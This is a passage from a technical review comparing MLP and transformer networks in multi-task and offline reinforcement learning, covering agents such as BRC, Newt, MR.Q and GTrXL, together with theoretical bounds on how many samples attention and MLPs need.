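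In another test, the researchers kept all of BRC's weights fixed and changed only the task embedding. The agent had learned to manipulate 85 objects, and they tested it on 29 new ones. For each new object, they used about 300 steps of experience to choose the best existing embedding, and the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time. A random embedding from training also worked fairly well, and most embeddings could handle most of the new objects. This suggests that the new objects needed much the same movements as the old ones, so manipulating them was more like reaching a new goal position than learning a new skill.

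These results show that an MLP can transfer what it has learned, but not that it transfers as well as a transformer, because the study included no transformer pretrained on the same tasks.

### World models built from MLPs

Some multi-task agents learn to predict the effects of their actions as well as the value of a state. Such a predictor is called a world model. TD-MPC2 turns the state into a compact list of numbers z and predicts how z changes after each action. Before it acts, it compares several sequences of future actions and favours the one with the highest predicted return,

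Σₖ γᵏr̂ₜ₊ₖ + γᴴ⁺¹V̂

where r̂ is a predicted reward, V̂ is the estimated value of the state after the sequence, and k runs from 0 to H. All its learned parts are MLPs, and it also predicts rewards and values over bins. Its largest version learned 80 tasks offline from 545 million recorded steps.

On the same 80 tasks, the billion-parameter BRC needed about 64,000 online steps per task to match TD-MPC2's final performance, nearly a hundred times fewer than TD-MPC2's recorded data contained. Much of that difference comes from learning online. When Nauman and colleagues trained BRC on the recordings instead, it did slightly worse than TD-MPC2 and clearly worse than online BRC. An MLP can therefore learn many tasks without large recordings, but this comparison does not show which architecture uses a given recording best.

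*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) extended TD-MPC2 to 200 tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and video games. The resulting agent, Newt, has 20 million trainable parameters, all in MLPs. It receives a state padded to 128 numbers and a written instruction describing the body and the task. A pretrained text encoder called CLIP turns the instruction into 512 numbers. CLIP's encoder is a transformer, but it stays fixed during training and only needs to process each instruction once.

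Newt trained online for 100 million steps in total, or 500,000 per task, and was more data-efficient than two model-free agents, PPO and FastTD3. It starts from 10 to 40 demonstrations per task and continues to draw half of each training batch from them. The 100 million steps exclude those used to produce the demonstrations, for which Hansen and colleagues trained 200 specialists for 5 million steps each, or a billion in total. Newt's results support the use of MLPs, but they also depend on imitation and recorded data.

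On 20 new tasks or bodies, the pretrained Newt averaged 0.192 before further training, against 0.013 for an untrained agent. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning without demonstrations, Newt averaged 0.868 and the initially untrained agent averaged 0.480. This demonstrates MLP transfer on a larger scale than BRC did, because Newt's pretraining covered many kinds of task.

### How much planning and size matter

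Newt's planning may not be essential. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied an agent called MR.Q to the same 200 tasks. MR.Q learns to predict future states, rewards and the end of an episode, but uses these predictions only to train its state encoder. Its actor chooses actions directly, without planning. The original single-task MR.Q uses MLPs for inputs that are lists of numbers.

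After 2 million steps, MR.Q scored 0.11 and Newt 0.08. MR.Q kept a smaller lead for most of the run, but the final scores were similar. Obando-Ceron and colleagues then fine-tuned both agents on 28 new tasks for 200,000 steps each, starting from networks pretrained for 10 million steps. MR.Q finished at 0.62 and Newt at 0.55, with MR.Q ahead on 17 of the tasks. The pretraining was only a tenth as long as in Newt's own study, so Newt may do better with more experience.

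An even simpler agent, without the encoder or the predictions, fed the raw state and the instruction's 512 numbers straight to the actor. It matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks on which the researchers tested it. Prediction improved on this baseline in three of the groups and led the network to use more of its capacity. On one set of tasks, 95% of the variation in the network's internal description of the state was spread over 89 dimensions with prediction, compared with 21 for the simpler agent.

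Liu and colleagues' agent, EfficientZero-Multitask, uses a small MLP and extensive planning. It has 16 million parameters, and its layers use normalisation and residual connections. Zero-padding gives all tasks the same input size, and a mask blocks actions a task does not allow. To plan, the agent searches a tree of possible actions with its world model, and it trains its policy to choose the action the search selects.

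Liu and colleagues argue that a world model avoids some gradient conflicts. One task may require a left turn and another a right turn, but the physical effect of turning left is the same in both. They estimate the experience needed for K tasks as

D + KR

where D is the cost of learning the dynamics and R the cost of learning one task's rewards. For an agent without a world model, they give K(D + R). If D is 9 units and R is 1, nine tasks cost 18 units with a world model and 90 without. This calculation assumes that agents without a world model gain nothing by sharing, whereas joint training halved the steps that BRC needed per task. It also assumes that all the tasks share the same dynamics, so it applies poorly to mixed bodies.

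With a limit of 1 million steps, EfficientZero-Multitask did much better than BRC on several humanoid tasks with hands, including running, where it scored 818 against BRC's 172. It did worse on a difficult sitting task, with 305 against 806. The default BRC critic is about 16 times the size of the whole EfficientZero-Multitask network, so a large critic isn't the only way to get good results from an MLP. In EfficientZero-Multitask's ablation, the most important component was a separate replay buffer for each task, which kept some tasks from displacing others in the training data.

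### Labels and a common input format

| Agent | Trained network | Tasks for one agent | How it identifies the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMAGO-2 | Transformer | 45 in Meta-World | Recent history |
| BRC | Residual MLP, with a convolutional encoder for Atari | Up to 85 | Learned embedding |
| TD-MPC2 | MLPs | 80 | Learned embedding |
| Newt | MLPs, with a fixed text encoder | 200 | Written instruction |
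| MR.Q | MLPs in its original design, with a fixed text encoder | 200 | Written instruction |
| EfficientZero-Multitask | Residual MLPs | 14 | Learned embedding |

Defenders of attention can reply that all the MLP agents here are given the task's identity, which a more general agent would have to work out for itself. BRC uses it to choose an embedding and to normalise rewards, and EfficientZero-Multitask uses it to keep separate replay buffers. AMAGO-2 has to infer the task from its history, which is where attention should help most.

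The task label may matter less than this suggests when tasks have different observations. Without written instructions, Newt's average score fell about 15%, from 0.438 to 0.371. The loss was largest where several tasks share the same observations, such as a set of manipulation tasks at one desk. In most other tasks, the state apparently contained enough information to identify the task.

Labels are more of a problem for new tasks, which have no learned embedding. Instructions can in principle describe any task, but Hansen and colleagues found that Newt followed them poorly. Told to push an unfamiliar object, it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Wrongly calling the object a cube, a word from training, raised success to 21%. For picking up objects, the wrong word reduced success from 10.5% to zero. Each training task had only one fixed instruction, so Newt had little opportunity to learn what individual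 words mean.

The other objection is that Newt's 128 input positions hold different readings in different tasks, a problem that limb and muscle tokens are meant to avoid. But Newt learned to control many kinds of body, so padding does not prevent an MLP from learning varied tasks, though it may limit what the tasks can share. In the MuJoCo, Box2D and Atari groups, Newt often did no better than simple behaviour cloning. Hansen and colleagues suggest that this is because tasks in those groups have little in common, but their experiments do not separate this explanation from the effects of padding.

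The padded MLP in the Arnold experiments was small compared with BRC's critic, and an MLP critic of that size might have done much better on the same muscles and sensors. But transformers can also use the loss functions and normalisation that helped BRC, and AMAGO-2 shows that a transformer can benefit from predicting values over bins. A fair test would give an MLP and a transformer the same tasks, losses and number of parameters, and compare them with and without task labels.

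## What theory says about samples: when attention needs fewer than an MLP

No one has run that test yet, but theory gives a partial answer for one kind of problem, in which the input contains many items, only a few of them matter, and which ones matter changes from example to example. A transformer provably learns such problems from a number of examples that hardly grows with the length of the input, while an MLP needs a number at least proportional to that length. Li and colleagues' survey describes transformers as needing more data than networks with strong built-in assumptions, but that does not mean attention needs more data on every problem.

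### Inputs that name their own relevant tokens

Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, call their version of this problem q-sparse token regression. The input has N tokens. Token i carries a vector xᵢ of d numbers and a list of q positions, tᵢ₁ to tᵢq. The correct output at position i is

yᵢ = g(x[tᵢ₁], …, x[tᵢq])

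where x[t] is the vector at position t, g is an unknown function, and q is much smaller than N. In an easier version, every position has the same list, so the whole input asks a single question. The table shows how many training examples each network needs.

| Network | One shared list | A separate list at each position |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer with at least q attention heads | Almost independent of N | Almost independent of N |
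| Recurrent network | Almost independent of N | At least a power of N |
| Feedforward network of any width | At least about Nd | At least about Nd |

An attention head is one of the attention operations that run in parallel within a layer. With fewer than q heads, the one-layer transformer fails no matter how many examples it sees, but this depends on g. A head returns a weighted average, so one head is enough when g is an average of the named tokens. The proof of failure uses a g that sums the squared lengths of the tokens, which the network can't recover from their average.

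### Why a fully connected first layer needs more examples

In the easier version, q = 1 and y = u·x[t], where u is an unknown list of d weights. The transformer gives each position a code vector. The dot product of a code with itself is 1, and with any other code it is at most ½. Codes with these properties need only about log N entries. A head takes the dot product of the named position's code with every token's code and multiplies the results by a learned scale. With 200 tokens and a scale of 20, the named token gets more than 99% of the attention weight. With 2,000 tokens, a scale of 24.6 has the same effect. The head then passes x[t] to a small MLP, which learns u once from all the examples.

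A plain MLP has separate first-layer weights for each of the Nd input numbers, so it has to learn u again for every position.

The proof uses the total size of the input. During training, each example changes the weights of a first-layer unit by some multiple of that example's input list. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, removes what was there at the start. After n examples, the weights of every first-layer unit are therefore a combination of n input lists, and the network cannot detect any part of a new input that lies outside those combinations. For random Gaussian inputs, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues show that the squared error, for the least favourable u, is at least

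1 − n/(Nd)

on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. With 20 tokens of 10 numbers each, 100 examples leave an error of at least 0.5. Extra width does not help, and neither do extra layers, even if those layers contain attention.

The obstacle is therefore the first layer, which treats the whole input as one list. Applying the same small MLP to every token avoids this problem, as does setting the first-layer weights from a description of each limb, as Xiong and colleagues do. In Tong and Pehlevan's in-context regression tests, plain MLPs failed when the input held more than 26 worked examples. An MLP-Mixer, which has no attention and alternates small shared MLPs within and across tokens, reached the best possible error even on long inputs. This suggests that sharing weights brings some of the benefit usually credited to attention, although the task does not test selection because every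 example matters.

A recurrent network also applies the same weights to every token. In the easier version, the tokens to keep are known from the start, so a small hidden state is enough. In the harder version, each position has its own list of tokens, so any token may be needed at some position and the hidden state has to preserve nearly all of them. An agent's task is closer to the easier version when it has to choose one action for one known target, and closer to the harder one when it finds out only later which past event it needs.

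### Growth rates and actual numbers

At d = 10, increasing N from 20 to 200 raises the feedforward bound from 200 examples to 2,000. The transformer's requirement grows only with a power of log N, and log N rises by a factor of 1.8. The informal statement of the theorem does not specify the power. If the power is two, the requirement roughly triples, but if it is four, the requirement rises 9.8 times, almost as much as the feedforward bound. The logarithm is a clear advantage only on much longer inputs. From 20 tokens to 20,000, the feedforward bound rises 1,000-fold, while the fourth power of log N rises about 120-fold.

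The constants are unknown too. Apart from the error in approximating g, the transformer's error is at most some unspecified factor times

√[(mq(d + q) + q³ + qd²) / n]

where m is the width of the small MLP that computes g. For q = 1, d = 10 and m = 2, the numerator is 123. If the unspecified factor were 1, the transformer would need 12,300 examples to bring this term down to 0.1, more than the MLP's 2,000 at N = 200. But 12,300 would be a sufficient number for the transformer, and 2,000 is a necessary number for the MLP, so the transformer may need far fewer and the MLP far more. The theorems show how the requirements grow, which leaves open which network needs less data for an input of a given size.

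Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also trained all three networks on synthetic data with q = 1 and d = 10, and counted the examples each needed to reach a set error, averaged over five runs. With separate lists, the recurrent and feedforward networks both needed many more examples on longer inputs. With one shared list, the recurrent network's count stayed much closer to the transformer's, while the feedforward network's rose steeply. The target error was 0.02 in the easier version and 0.7 in the harder one, which is lenient if always answering zero gives an error of about 1.

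After training on inputs of 100 tokens, the attention weights matched the code comparison used in the proof, so the transformer can learn the lookup through ordinary training. The input made this easier by giving the named position in the same code as the tokens' own positions. The researchers expect earlier layers to learn such codes in practice.

### Sparse token selection

An earlier result, often cited alongside this one, concerns the size of the network rather than the number of samples. In *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied a task whose output is the average of q named tokens out of T. They proved that gradient descent trains a one-layer transformer with a width of about d + q log T to solve it. A fully connected network whose first layer has fewer than Td units always has some error.

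That error can be tiny. In their experiment T was 200, q was 3 and d was 5, so the threshold is 1,000 units. For a network with fewer units, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.0017, while always answering zero would give an error of about 1.67. The layers in BRC's critic are 4,096 units wide, which would be well above the threshold.

The proof also assumes unlimited data, and Wang and colleagues leave open how many examples are needed. Their transformer trained on 256 new examples per update and took about 10,000 updates, or roughly 2.6 million examples, to converge on inputs longer than those in training. After training on 200-token inputs, it could handle up to 400 tokens, provided that the position codes were redrawn at random throughout training. With fixed codes, the error on longer inputs never fell to zero. A plain MLP built for 200 tokens has no weights for a 201st, so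 the case for attention is stronger for a robot that may encounter extra objects than for one that never will.

### Finding a token by its content

A robot told to fetch the red cup has to find the relevant token by its content, because instructions rarely give a position number. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task in which one token at a random position determines the answer. That token's numbers tend to point in a hidden direction that the network must learn. Softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error on this task, but attention without the softmax cannot. If nothing marks the relevant token, no network can do well. With ten tokens, the error is then at least 0.9, compared with 1 for always answering zero.

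Attention can also detect weaker signals than linear classifiers can. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) analyzes the task of telling whether a weak signal is present in a few randomly placed tokens. The signal strength that attention needs grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, while the strength that linear classifiers need grows with its square root. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 therefore doubles the strength attention needs and multiplies the strength linear classifiers need by ten. An MLP is more flexible than a linear classifier, so its disadvantage relative to attention might be smaller.

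The transformer has to learn what to look for, which also takes data. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, study a simplified model in which heads learn useful features only once the number of examples passes a threshold proportional to the length of the token vectors. Weaker features have higher thresholds. Below the threshold, heads may still come to differ, but only by fitting noise in the training set. The derivation rests on an unproved assumption from statistical physics, although numerical experiments agree with its predictions. The researchers found a similar pattern in small language models, where heads that track grammar appeared fairly abruptly as training text increased. With too little data, then, a transformer may get none of the advantage that the theorems predict.

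### Symbols never seen in training

Suppose a network learns to say whether two symbols are the same from the pairs AA, BB, AB and BA, and is then tested on CC and CD. If each symbol has its own one-hot input, no training example trains the weights for C and D. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proves that MLPs trained with standard methods fail on unseen symbols in a large family of such tasks, regardless of the amount of data. Transformers can succeed because attention compares tokens with each other directly.

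Transformers need many examples and many different symbols to generalize to unseen symbols, even for very simple rules. The theoretical guarantee that they can do so covers only a very wide one-layer transformer in which training adjusts the last layer. In experiments, adding one trainable number to each attention head, which makes direct comparison easier, cut the data needed by about a factor of ten, so the standard transformer needs more data than attention requires. When the answer is an unseen symbol, large transformers fail even at copying it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues corrected this by adding a second number to each head.

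The result for MLPs depends on the input format. In Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, each symbol is a random vector, and both symbols in a pair use the same set of vectors. Four hidden units are then enough to compare them. If s(z) is the sum of the entries of z, the units can compute

|s(z) + s(z′)| − ρ|s(z) − s(z′)|

For identical symbols, the second term is zero and the result is positive. For different symbols, the result is negative with a probability of about 94% at ρ = 10 and 99.4% at ρ = 100. Trained MLPs also handled unseen symbols after learning from only a few, as long as training substantially changed their internal features. When those features stayed close to their random starting values, the MLPs needed far more symbols.

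For a robot, this means that an MLP can in principle compare new objects described by size, shape and position. New objects and tasks are much harder to handle when they are identified only by a new entry in a one-hot vector.

### From independent examples to an agent's experience

The sample bounds assume independent, correctly labeled examples, but an agent's consecutive states are nearly identical. In a 500-step Meta-World episode, the goal stays the same, so the agent gets 500 states but only one example of which goal to pursue. The number of varied episodes probably matters more than the number of steps for learning what to select.

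The policy also determines which examples the agent sees. If the agent learns early to fetch one easy object, its later data will contain many successes with that object and few with the others. In temporal-difference learning, the training targets also change with the value estimate, and an attention head trained on poor early targets may learn to select the wrong token. Behaviour cloning is closer to the setting of the theorems because each recorded state comes with a fixed action to copy, but the states within an episode still resemble each other.

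Some control problems also depend on a different skill, updating a running state. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and recurrent networks to add up sequences of numbers modulo m, a simple stand-in for tracking how a situation changes. With m = 5 and a maximum length of 20, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it could write out the running totals after reading the whole sequence. It needed 2 million if it had to give each total as the number arrived, which is closer to how an agent acts. Recurrent networks did best with the second format. The transformers also shared little of what they learned between sequences of different lengths. Attention can therefore save data on looking up information but use data inefficiently when tracking a changing state, though these experiments did not include an MLP.

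If the relevant inputs never change, the model does not have to find them. Duranthon and colleagues point out that their task becomes ordinary regression when the first token always carries the information. The Nd bound still applies to a network that receives all N tokens, because the argument about combinations of training inputs still holds. But the designer can now delete the irrelevant tokens and leave the MLP with d inputs, which is impossible when a different token matters each time.

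Attention also loses most of its advantage when the state is short. For Meta-World's 39 readings, the feedforward bound would be 39 independent examples, which is negligible beside the 2 million steps per task that McLean and colleagues allow. But a 500-step history in Meta-World contains 22,500 numbers, so the bound would be 22,500 episodes, or more than 11 million steps, if each episode supplied only one independent example.

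### A walking robot and a fetching robot

A single walking robot might have 20 joint and body readings. Nearly all of them matter at every step, and each keeps its place in the list, so q is close to N and attention has little to select. The q³ term in the transformer's bound is then 8,000, compared with a feedforward bound of 20 examples. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect a transformer to need fewer examples here, though these bounds do not prove that the MLP learns faster.

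The theorems fit much better when a robot is told which of 50 objects to fetch. If 10 numbers describe each object, an MLP receives 500 numbers and has to learn to reach for the object in input slot 7 separately from the one in slot 8. A transformer can learn one way of reaching and apply it to whichever object the instruction selects. In the Arnold experiments, the fingertip tasks that accounted for the transformer's lead over the padded MLP had a somewhat similar structure.

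Even for the fetching robot, the designer may be able to avoid the problem. If the software already identifies the object the instruction refers to, one line of code can copy that object's 10 numbers into a fixed slot, and an MLP can learn to reach for the object using those numbers. Attention is more useful when the agent has to work out which object is meant, as with "the cup nearest the door", or when the objects in the way also change with each request.

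## How much data each needs when trained from scratch

On D4RL's walking and running tasks, where attention has little to select, an MLP agent reached its best score with about a quarter of the recorded data that a transformer agent needed. But the agents used different learning algorithms, and the order reversed when the reward came only at the end of each episode. Other studies of data needs have similar problems, and most train agents on one task at a time.

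### Conservative Q-learning and the Decision Transformer

*When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared a Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded actions given a target return, with an MLP trained by conservative Q-learning (CQL).

CQL is temporal-difference learning with a penalty that lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the recordings. Without the penalty, the search for the best next action would tend to select an action whose value the network overestimates, and the error would spread to the estimates for earlier states.

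Suppose a state has two actions, and the network assigns a value of 3 to the recorded action and 5 to the other. A softmax turns these values into shares of 0.12 and 0.88. The penalty pushes the unrecorded action's value down with a strength of 0.88, its share, and pushes the recorded action's value up with the same strength, 1 − 0.12. Once the recorded action's value is higher by 2, both pushes weaken to 0.12. The policy therefore stays close to the recorded behaviour unless the rewards strongly favour another action.

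Bhargava and colleagues ranked the recorded episodes by return and trained each agent on the top portion, varying how much they included. CQL reached its highest score with about 5% of the data and the Decision Transformer with about 20%. In the "medium replay" datasets, which contain 100,000 to 200,000 steps, that is roughly 5,000 to 10,000 steps for CQL and 20,000 to 40,000 for the Decision Transformer. Adding worse episodes sometimes lowered CQL's score but never the Decision Transformer's, probably because the target return separates good episodes from bad.

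Trained on all the data, CQL averaged 83.6 and the Decision Transformer 77.5. Bhargava and colleagues then moved each episode's total reward to its last step, leaving the states and actions unchanged. CQL fell to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer scored 76.6 and became the more sample-efficient agent. CQL has to pass the final reward back through the episode one step at a time, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 999 steps away has a weight of 0.00004. The Decision Transformer avoids this because every step is labeled with the episode's total return.

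Moving the rewards to the end of each episode may have put CQL at an unfair disadvantage. The final reward then depends on everything that happened earlier, which the final state doesn't show, so a value function based on the state alone can't predict it properly. On a maze task with naturally sparse rewards, CQL stayed ahead, scoring 19.9 against the Decision Transformer's 6.7, though mazes also favour CQL because they require stitching together parts of different episodes. On two robot-arm tasks with machine-generated recordings, the Decision Transformer did far better than CQL with either kind of reward.

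The fourfold difference in data therefore can't be attributed to the network. The Decision Transformer had about 730,000 parameters and read the last 20 steps, while CQL's MLPs had 1.1 million and read only the current state. The learning algorithms also differed, and the effect of moving the rewards suggests that this difference mattered a great deal.

### Keeping imitation and changing the network

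In a closer test, Bhargava and colleagues removed the target return from the Decision Transformer, limited its input to one time step, and compared it with an MLP trained by ordinary behaviour cloning. Both learned from Robomimic, a collection of robot-arm recordings that includes 200 demonstrations of each task by one skilled person. Both succeeded every time at lifting a cube and about 95% of the time at moving a can. On the harder Square task, the MLP succeeded 78.7% of the time and the transformer 52%. On Transport, the longest task, the MLP succeeded 29.3% of the time and the transformer 0%.

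This gap is probably weak evidence about attention. If the one time step forms a single token, the softmax gives it a weight of 1 and attention reduces to a linear layer. The transformer is then a network with shortcut connections and normalisation, trained with its own settings. The transformer was not always worse. On machine-generated recordings, it did better than the MLP at lifting the cube and worse at moving the can.

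An MLP can also take a target return as input. *RvS* (Emmons et al., 2021) trained a two-layer MLP to predict the recorded action from the current state and the average reward over the rest of the episode. On D4RL's walking and running tasks, the MLP scored 54.7 and the Decision Transformer scored 57.0. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze, the MLP scored 25.6 and the Decision Transformer 19.8. Giving the MLP the goal's location instead of a target reward raised its AntMaze score to 53.5, a much larger difference than the one between the two networks.

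Both networks learned from the same recordings, so these scores show how well each performs with a fixed amount of data. They don't directly measure how little data each needs. The MLP also had a tuning advantage, because Emmons and colleagues adjusted its width and regularisation for each group of tasks but ran the Decision Transformer on AntMaze with its default settings.

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, used the sparse-reward version of D4RL, on which the Decision Transformer had previously done very well. They trained an MLP to clone the 10% of episodes with the highest returns. The MLP averaged 78.2, while the Decision Transformer, trained on all the episodes, averaged 75.4. The MLP had about half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time.

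The MLP's lead of 2.8 points is small compared with the standard deviation of about 6 across the five runs. It comes mostly from the medium-replay recordings, where the MLP scored 69.4 and the transformer 58.8. On the "medium" recordings, the transformer was slightly ahead. Omori and colleagues argue that when the only reward comes at the end, a target return only marks which episodes are good, and a filter does this more simply.

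They also trained the Decision Transformer on the filtered episodes, so that both networks had the same data. It scored 72.9 on D4RL, below the MLP. On the two Robomimic tasks, it succeeded 91% of the time and the MLP 89%, effectively a tie. The transformer used 20 steps of history on D4RL and only one on Robomimic, so the longer history may have contributed to its lower D4RL score.

### Online learning with missing information

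In online reinforcement learning, transformers are usually compared with recurrent networks. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) compared them with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a common recurrent design, changing only the sequence network and keeping the learning algorithm the same. Some of their tasks used simulated walking robots with either the positions or the velocities missing from the input. These tasks need very little memory, because an agent can work out a velocity from two successive positions. Over 1.5 million steps and ten runs per task, the transformers were less sample-efficient than the LSTMs on most of these tasks.

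*POPGym* (Morad et al., 2023) reports a similar result on varied tasks with incomplete observations. The GRU, a simplified relative of the LSTM, was the best general-purpose memory tested.

The order changed when the agent had to remember something for a long time. In one of Ni and colleagues' mazes, a signal at the start shows which way to turn at the far end of a corridor. Transformers solved the maze even when they had to remember the signal for 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250. In a harder version, the agent starts one step away from the signal and must first walk back to see it, but is rewarded for doing so only at the end. Both networks failed when the corridor took 250 steps. The transformer could remember the signal, but it was no better than the LSTM at learning that an early action had caused a much later reward.

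None of this compares transformers with MLPs. At the end of the corridor, an MLP given only the current position can do no better than guess. For the robots with missing velocities, an MLP given two successive positions would be a natural baseline, but the study did not include one.

### A small transformer against an MLP

Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025) compared the two more directly in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*. They kept the learning algorithm's settings fixed and replaced the MLP with a one-layer transformer that reads the last ten observations. On fully observed MuJoCo tasks, such as making a robot run or reach a target, the transformer learned about as well as the MLP when both used the off-policy method TD3. With the on-policy method PPO, neither network learned properly.

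They used another off-policy method, SAC, on three tasks from ManiSkill3, a simulator for robot manipulation.

| Task | Transformer | MLP | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 65% | 59% | 22% |
| Picking up a cube | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Turning a cube with three fingers | 94% | 85% | 90% |

Kachaev and colleagues describe three runs per agent, but their settings list four random seeds for MuJoCo and six for ManiSkill3, so the number of runs is unclear. The percentages are success rates after a given amount of training, so they don't show how many steps each network would need to reach the same level. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a transformer always needs much more experience than an MLP. In principle, the nine earlier observations gave the transformer no useful information, since the current one was enough.

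Kachaev and colleagues then enlarged both networks on two MuJoCo tasks, from 51,000 parameters to 320,000, 1 million and 5 million, without retuning the learning algorithm. Performance dropped sharply for the larger MLPs and less for the larger transformers. The MLPs were plain, and most of the larger ones were deeper as well as wider. The transformers had shortcut connections and normalisation, which also let BRC's MLP critic keep improving at far larger sizes. The comparison is therefore better evidence for those components than for attention.

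### Why a transformer may need more experience

A transformer that reads a history has to learn which parts to ignore, while an MLP that receives only the current state does not. Before training, the transformer's attention scores are usually close to equal, so each of ten time steps gets about 10% of the weight. If only the latest step matters, about 90% of the weight goes to the other nine. A residual connection carries the latest observation past the attention operation, but the network still adds the mixture of all ten steps to it.

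Bhargava and colleagues found that giving the Decision Transformer more than one step of history did not help on D4RL, and they suspect that longer histories let it overfit to particular episodes. On Atari, scores rose until the history reached 64 steps. Kachaev and colleagues found that observations alone were enough on fully observed tasks. When they hid the velocities, the transformer did best with one token per step that combined the observation, the previous action and the reward.

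Sharing a network between the actor and the critic can also make training unstable. It saves parameters, but the critic is trained to predict returns accurately, while the actor is trained to find actions with higher predicted returns. When Kachaev and colleagues let both update the same transformer, the gradients grew extremely large and learning collapsed. Training was stable with two separate transformers, and also with a shared one that only the actor's updates could change, which uses fewer parameters. MLPs with a shared first layer had a similar problem, so poor results from a shared transformer should not be taken as evidence against attention.

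The way a program cuts stored episodes into training slices can also leave gaps in the training. Suppose a transformer reads ten steps and learns to choose an action only for the last one. If every slice lies within one episode, the first nine steps of an episode never appear in the last position, so the agent gets no practice at choosing actions there. A two-legged robot may fall over before it reaches the steps it has practised. An MLP avoids this problem because each state is a separate training example.

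Kachaev and colleagues fixed the gap either by letting slices start in the previous episode or by filling the missing steps with copies of the first observation. On a cube-picking task, both changes raised the final success rate and the rewards in the opening steps. Training the transformer to choose an action at every position worked about as well but required more computation.

### GTrXL: starting with almost no memory

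In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Parisotto, Song and colleagues found that an ordinary transformer often learned nothing in online training. They changed two details of each layer and called the result the Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL).

If x is a layer's input and f is either its attention operation or its small MLP, the original design computes

LayerNorm(x + f(x))

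where LayerNorm is layer normalisation, which therefore rescales the current observation again at every layer. Parisotto and colleagues moved the normalisation inside, to give

x + f(LayerNorm(x))

If f starts near zero, x now passes through the whole network almost unchanged. The agent therefore begins by reacting to the current observation, much as an MLP would, and can learn to use its memory later. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that this order helps because an agent needs basic skills, such as walking, before it can benefit from remembering where it has been.

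GTrXL also replaces the addition with a gate. If y is the output of f after negative numbers become zero, the gate returns

(1 − z)x + zh, with z = σ(Wy + Ux − b)

where h is a new value computed from x and y, W and U are learned matrices, and σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. At z = 0 the layer passes x on unchanged, and at z = 1 it replaces x with h. Setting b to 2 at the start makes z about 0.12 if the learned terms are close to zero, so 88% of x gets through. A four-layer network has eight gates in a row, which leave about 36% of the original signal on the direct path. With b at 0, z would be 0.5 and only 0.4% would remain. In a test with ten runs of each version, the network that started with b at 2 learned much faster.

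The main test was DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a first-person 3D world that one agent learns at the same time. A score of 100 is human level. All the networks trained for 10 billion steps with the same algorithm.

| Network | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9 million | 99.3 |
| Transformer with the usual normalisation | 29 million | 5.0 |
| Transformer with the normalisation moved | 29 million | 107.0 |
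| GTrXL, half width | 22 million | 111.5 |
| GTrXL, full width | 66 million | 117.6 |

Moving the normalisation raised the score from 5.0 to 107.0 without adding any parameters. Someone who tested only the usual design might have concluded that transformers cannot learn these tasks. The gates added less to the score but made training more reliable. On a separate maze task with 25 settings, training diverged in 16% of runs with only the normalisation moved and in none with GTrXL. GTrXL also needed far fewer steps than the LSTM on that maze and was the only network to reach human level within 2 billion steps.

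GTrXL's lead over the LSTM on DMLab-30 came mostly from tasks that require memory. Even the half-width GTrXL had more than twice as many parameters as the LSTM. GTrXL did poorly on Kachaev and colleagues' fully observed MuJoCo tasks. Their transformer had no gates but applied normalisation in the same place as GTrXL, so gates may not be necessary in a one-layer network with a short history.

### An MLP as a temporary teacher

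Another remedy is to let a simpler network do the early reinforcement learning. In *Accelerating Transformers in Online RL*, Zelezetsky, Kovalev and Panov (2025) trained an MLP teacher by ordinary reinforcement learning while a transformer cloned its actions. They used an LSTM teacher instead when observations were incomplete, and a convolutional network for images. Once the transformer had learned the basics, it replaced the teacher and continued learning online with the teacher's critic.

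After the cloning stage, the transformer was still worse than its teacher, but further training brought it level with the MLP and LSTM baselines, and above them on some tasks. Zelezetsky and colleagues report that it reached this level in fewer steps. A fair count would also include the teacher's steps, because this training method depends on them.

Training with a teacher also allowed a much smaller replay buffer than the million steps that off-policy agents often store. With a buffer of only 10,000 to 20,000 steps, transformers trained from scratch failed on three MuJoCo tasks, while those with a teacher learned with little or no loss of performance. The smaller buffer saves memory, not experience, because the agent keeps collecting new steps and discarding old ones. On an image-based task, the teacher also shortened training by roughly eight to ten hours.

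### Attention collapse in value functions

Transformers can also get worse at estimating values as they get larger. *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) trained transformer critics of 0.4 million to 26 million parameters on recorded robot-manipulation data. On one group of five tasks, average success fell from 46% with the smallest critic to 6% with the largest. The larger critics put nearly all their attention on a few tokens, and their value estimates jumped sharply between similar actions.

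Dong and colleagues measured this concentration by the entropy of each token's attention weights,

H = −Σ Aⱼ log Aⱼ

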